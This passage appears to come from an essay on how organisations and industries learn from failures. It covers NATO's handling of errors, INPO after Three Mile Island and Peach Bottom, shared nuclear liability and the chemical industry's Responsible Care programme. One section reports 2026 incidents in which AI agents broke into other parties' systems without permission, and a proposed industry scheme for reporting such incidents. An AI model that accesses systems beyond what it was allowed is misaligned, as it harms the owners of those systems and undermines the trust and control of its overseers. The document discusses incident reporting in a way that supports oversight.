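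Because public inquiries follow disasters, the 54 cases include no organisation that noticed a problem, fixed it and never made the news. Many successful organisations may handle problems almost as badly as those in the cases but have better luck.

### How NATO remembers its mistakes

An organisation has to remember a mistake to learn from it, but staff at international organisations change jobs often. In *NATO's Lessons in Crisis* (2018), the political scientist Heidi Hardt studied how NATO copes with this. She interviewed 120 of its ambassadors and senior political and military officials anonymously. According to her university's summary (UCI, 2018), NATO has offices to collect lessons, but its senior officials mostly pass on the difficult ones privately, through people they know.

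Officials have reasons not to report errors through the official channel. In War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, Hardt explains that officials who report which person or state did what wrong in an operation may damage their own careers and relations among the allies. *A Reactive Culture*, a chapter of her book, adds that consensus makes it hard for the allies to agree formally that something was an error, since any government that fears embarrassment can block agreement by objecting.

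Another chapter, *Speak No Evil*, describes an experiment in which Hardt tested whether the officials' willingness to record or share knowledge of a strategic error depended on who had called it one: the United States, NATO's own secretariat or the international media. They were slightly more willing when the secretariat had, and less willing when the United States had. The second result is surprising, since the strongest member might be expected to get its way. One possible reason is that once Washington has called something an error, officials who record it are taking sides between governments. An experiment built into an interview can't show what officials do when a real report is due, and the secretariat's effect was small. But the results fit the reasons the officials gave for keeping quiet.

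If A is the largest valve maker and its delegate calls the two-year interval a mistake, the other firms may be more reluctant to record that in the minutes, because they will see it as a competitor's move. They would probably be more receptive if an engineer employed by the committee said the same thing. This gives a consortium a practical reason to have its own staff.

*Knowledge Guardians in Informal Networks* (2024), a later chapter by Hardt, finds that NATO's knowledge of its errors depends on a few well-connected officials. If one of them retires early, the alliance may lose knowledge of an error that cost civilian lives. This finding counts against Erskine's account, at least as a description of NATO, and fits Levy's view better. It doesn't refute Erskine, who says what learning would require and does not claim that organisations usually manage it. But it does mean that a critic should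 not take the existence of a lessons office as proof that an organisation learns.

An institution may record a lesson and still not act on it. Aanstoos and Hardt (2026), in *Formal Learning and Implementation in Military Operations*, interviewed 17 officials who handle lessons and doctrine in the American, British, French and Canadian armed forces. The officials were most likely to pick a lesson for action when an expert they knew and trusted inside the military recommended it. That is a sensible way to sort a long list, but it may lead them to ignore a good warning from an outsider or an unknown junior officer. The valve committee would run the same risk if someone its delegates had never met compared the crack reports.

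## Whether industries learn together after a disaster

The UN and NATO mostly had to learn from their own mistakes. After an industrial accident, the lesson also matters to firms that weren't involved, and they may have to learn it from a competitor. American nuclear operators and chemical makers each set up joint schemes to deal with this, with different results.

### Three Mile Island and the nuclear institute

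On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor's core melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and its operators had made the same mistake before one of them worked out what was wrong. Engineers at the company that built both reactors wrote memos urging it to warn its other customers, but it sent no warning.

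Before the end of 1979 the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), with its own staff in Atlanta. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. INPO collects fault reports from all the plants, circulates the lessons and inspects each plant. Around 2011, according to the trade magazine Oil & Gas Journal, its inspection teams had about 20 members, some of them on loan from other operators. Each inspection took five or six weeks, and the teams covered all 66 sites every two years.

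INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the industry's chief executives at their annual meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues who know it. The operators also jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to plants and the cost of buying replacement power. It requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the grades when setting premiums.

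### How INPO pressed the owner of Peach Bottom

The Philadelphia Electric Company resisted this pressure for years at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant. In January 1988, Zack Pate, INPO's president, described the history in a letter to a committee of the company's directors. Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded it with a covering letter to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator.

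In December 1984 INPO had found that the plant's performance was declining and told the chief executive in person. A year later it called the plant's standards "unacceptably low" and graded it 5. In April 1986 Pate met privately with the company's top two executives about an incident in which operators had mishandled the control rods. The company had not trained its operators on similar incidents at other plants, which was the failure INPO existed to prevent. That autumn the plant's grade improved from 5 to 4.

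On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. Witnesses in the company's internal interviews said that on one occasion everyone in the control room had been asleep, and that operators had played video games and held rubber-band fights there.

The chief executive then asked INPO to assemble a panel of advisers from the industry, but his managers kept blaming the plant's staff. In September the chief operating officer told Pate that outside consultants had found no fault at head office. The next day the consultants' president told Pate that they had found fault there and had informed the company weeks before. INPO again graded the plant 5. When its team presented further findings in October, the chief executive asked why they were telling him this, since the company had just reorganised.

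By then Pate had bypassed the executives, telling the directors' committee in August that head office had not changed its approach and that any improvements were unlikely to last. In December the company refused to let INPO see its interviews, and Pate got access only by insisting that a safety organisation had an inherent right to the facts. INPO normally keeps its findings confidential, but it wanted his January letter made public.

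In his covering letter, Austin wrote that senior management accepted full responsibility, though he thought Pate had raised no substantive new issues. He resigned five days later, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a campaign group. The NRC also fined the company, at the time its largest penalty against a utility (NRC, 1988). The plant did not restart until 1989.

This is weaker evidence for peer pressure than it may seem. INPO's private warnings failed for more than two years, and the NRC closed the plant. The NRC also told the company that it was wrong to blame everything on the operators. INPO mainly helped by taking the same message to the directors, who could not easily dismiss their own industry's organization as an ignorant regulator.

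The case also complicates Erin Miller's worry that people stop looking for culprits once they can blame an organisation. Here the managers blamed individuals to protect the organisation. The operators who slept on duty were plainly at fault, but so were the people who had run the plant so badly that sleeping became normal.

### One operator's accident, everyone's bill

Operators also have a direct financial interest in one another's safety. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, amended in 1975 to add a shared fund, requires each site to carry $500 million of ordinary liability insurance. If an accident does more damage than that, every operator pays an equal charge for each reactor it runs, up to about $158 million per reactor plus a 5 per cent surcharge. Operators pay no more than about $25 million per reactor in any year. With some 95 reactors, the charges could raise more than $15 billion.

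Suppose an accident does $3 billion of damage. The plant's own insurance pays the first $500 million, and the remaining $2.5 billion is divided among 95 reactors, or about $26 million each. A company with 20 reactors therefore pays about $526 million, even if it has the best safety record in the country. The company that caused the accident pays the same charge per reactor as every other company.

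This is Feinberg's liability without fault. He thought such arrangements fair when the members could keep an eye on one another, and INPO's inspections let the operators do that. But the shared charge cannot explain why they founded INPO. The rule was already in force at the time of Three Mile Island, and the most an operator could then owe was $5 million per reactor. Congress raised this to $63 million only in 1988. The operators had more to fear from public opposition, or from a regulator that might close every plant because of one company's carelessness. (No accident has yet been expensive enough to trigger the charge.)

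Shared insurance can even make firms less careful, because others pay for part of the harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses, such as monitoring its customers and charging risky ones more, outweigh this effect. The equal charge under Price-Anderson involves no monitoring and is no higher for riskier operators. The operators' own insurer does more to prevent losses, because its premiums depend partly on what INPO's inspectors find.

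### Responsible Care

In December 1984 toxic gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. Union Carbide paid a $470 million settlement in 1989, and no other chemical maker had to contribute.

Canadian chemical makers responded with a programme called Responsible Care, and in 1988 the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made it a condition of membership. Members promised to follow principles and codes of practice on matters such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. The association could in theory expel a company that ignored the codes, but each company assessed its own progress and nobody checked whether members followed the codes.

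Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the official register of toxic releases to follow roughly 3,600 factories, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They compared each factory's pollution, weighted by toxicity, with the amount expected for its size and line of business. Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. Once the programme was under way, members improved more slowly than non-members.

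Such a comparison can mislead, because the firms that join may differ from the others in ways the data do not show. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger addressed this in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), using data on about 3,300 plants from 1988 to 2001. To separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining, they predicted whether a plant's owner would join from the characteristics of the owner's other plants. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase was roughly equal to four years of that decline. The estimate depends on the assumption that conditions at the other plants affect this plant's pollution only through membership, which would be false if a firm managed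 all its plants badly.

However, Bhopal was an accident, and routine pollution is a poor measure of whether the industry learned to prevent accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied accidents separately in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013). Using a similar method, they estimated that membership cut accidents by about three a year for every 100 plants, or roughly two thirds. The usual verdict that Responsible Care failed is therefore too simple. Managers already have strong reasons to prevent explosions, which wreck the plant and may kill their staff, but they have weaker reasons to cut legal emissions that drift over the neighbours, and the codes without checks seem to have added little to those.

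In the mid-2000s the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, began to require members to be certified by outside auditors instead of vouching for themselves, and to publish more figures on their performance. But an auditor mainly checks whether a company has a proper management system, with targets, records and someone in charge. A plant can have all of these and still pollute more than its neighbour. None of the three studies can show whether certification helped, because their data stop in 1996 or 2001.

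### What separates the two cases

| | INPO | Responsible Care before certification | Responsible Care with certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks a member | INPO staff and engineers from other operators | The member itself | Auditors whom the member hires |
| What a bad result leads to | A poor grade in front of other chief executives, dearer insurance | Little | No certificate, and possibly loss of membership |
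| Who pays for one member's accident | All operators, above $500 million | That member | That member |

The American nuclear industry's safety record improved under inspection, sanctions and shared losses, but it is hard to tell whether they caused the improvement. In 1980 a typical reactor shut itself down in an unplanned emergency stop about seven times a year, and by the late 1990s this happened less than once a year. However, every operator joined the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), so there are no non-members to compare with, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tightened its own rules in the same years. There is better evidence about the effects of the chemical industry's weaker scheme, because many chemical makers stayed outside it and can be compared with members.

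The industries also differed before either scheme began. American electricity companies in 1979 were mostly regional monopolies, so they could show their faults to a neighbour without losing customers. Chemical makers were rivals with trade secrets. Oil & Gas Journal doubted for similar reasons that INPO's model would suit offshore drilling. That industry has more firms, its rigs move around, there can be several right ways to drill a well, and meetings between competitors raise problems with competition law. The valve makers are more like the oil and chemical companies than the electricity monopolies.

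Nobody can tell which difference mattered, because there are only two cases and they differ in at least five ways. The Bangladesh Accord had inspectors and sanctions and got factories repaired without pooling losses, which suggests that pooling isn't necessary. But its signatories were inspecting their suppliers, which is easier than inspecting each other.

Inspection and sanctions do not always work either. INPO had been inspecting the Davis-Besse nuclear plant for two decades when, in 2002, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

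### A scheme for sharing AI incidents

After the break-ins by AI models in 2026, some technology companies proposed a joint scheme, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), in a draft released on 4 August. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped to write it as members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia had launched in July. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report any incident in which an AI system got into someone else's system without permission, along with some near misses. They would send SAFE a confidential report within four business days and, where appropriate, publish preliminary findings within 30 days. A company's belief that its model was in a simulation would not be a defence.

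SAFE would then look for recurring faults and recommend remedies, which nobody did between Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presents it as a scheme for learning "rather than" blame or enforcement. It would have no inspectors or grades, and its members would not share one another's losses.

SAFE's drafters modelled it on NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation, under which the American aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation. Axios notes that SAFE offers no such protection, so a company that reports an incident could be giving evidence to people suing it. An Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". But OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had caused the best-known incidents, did not belong to the alliance in August, according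 to Cybersecurity Dive.

SAFE has not yet been tested. Control of the alliance passed to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, on 2 September. THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) still described SAFE as a proposal, and that month the alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, listed it as a request for comments.

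The need for this is fairly clear. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026), Manifold Security, which sells protection for AI systems, counted 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. The median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days, though some of that may have passed before anyone noticed. Fewer than a quarter of the disclosures fully explained the cause.

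Governments may act before the companies do. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reports that in October OpenAI supported rules on incident reporting but did not commit to a deadline. Later that month, Singapore's prime minister suggested a separate pilot scheme among countries, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*.

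### Whether only organised bodies learn

Erskine's account of institutional learning implies that an industry can learn collectively only through an organisation that can reflect on a failure and change its own structure. Comparing INPO with the chemical association shows that having an organisation is not enough, but it cannot show whether one is necessary, because both count as organisations. The chemical association responded to Bhopal by writing codes and later adding auditors. Those are the changes Erskine looks for, unless outside pressure disqualifies them as coerced. Yet the association's members cut pollution from their factories more slowly than non-members did.

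A single company can also fail to learn from its accidents. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the US commission's 2011 report on the Deepwater Horizon spill, describes three life-threatening accidents at BP's Grangemouth complex in Scotland in 2000. The chief executive told staff that BP would learn from them. Two years later, BP decided not to replace outdated equipment at its Texas City refinery, partly because of the cost. In 2005 that equipment caused an explosion that killed 15 workers.

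The chemical makers outside the association are a difficult case for Erskine. They had no common procedure or promise, yet they improved faster than the members. One likely reason is the register of toxic releases that King and Lenox used, which Congress created in 1986 in response to Bhopal. It let newspapers and neighbours see what each factory released, whether or not its owner belonged to the association. Erskine could reply that these firms adapted separately and the group learned nothing. That is consistent, but people living next to a factory care more about what it releases than about whether the firm or the group learned.

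Three Mile Island supports her argument better. Other operators could not have learned about the stuck valve at Davis-Besse from their own records, and the manufacturer, which knew about it, did not tell them. Someone had to collect the reports and pass them on, and after 1979 the operators had a permanent body, INPO, to do it. This also affected blame, because the operators at Three Mile Island could say that nobody had told them about the earlier valve, whereas Philadelphia Electric had INPO to tell it about control rods at other plants and still did not train its staff.
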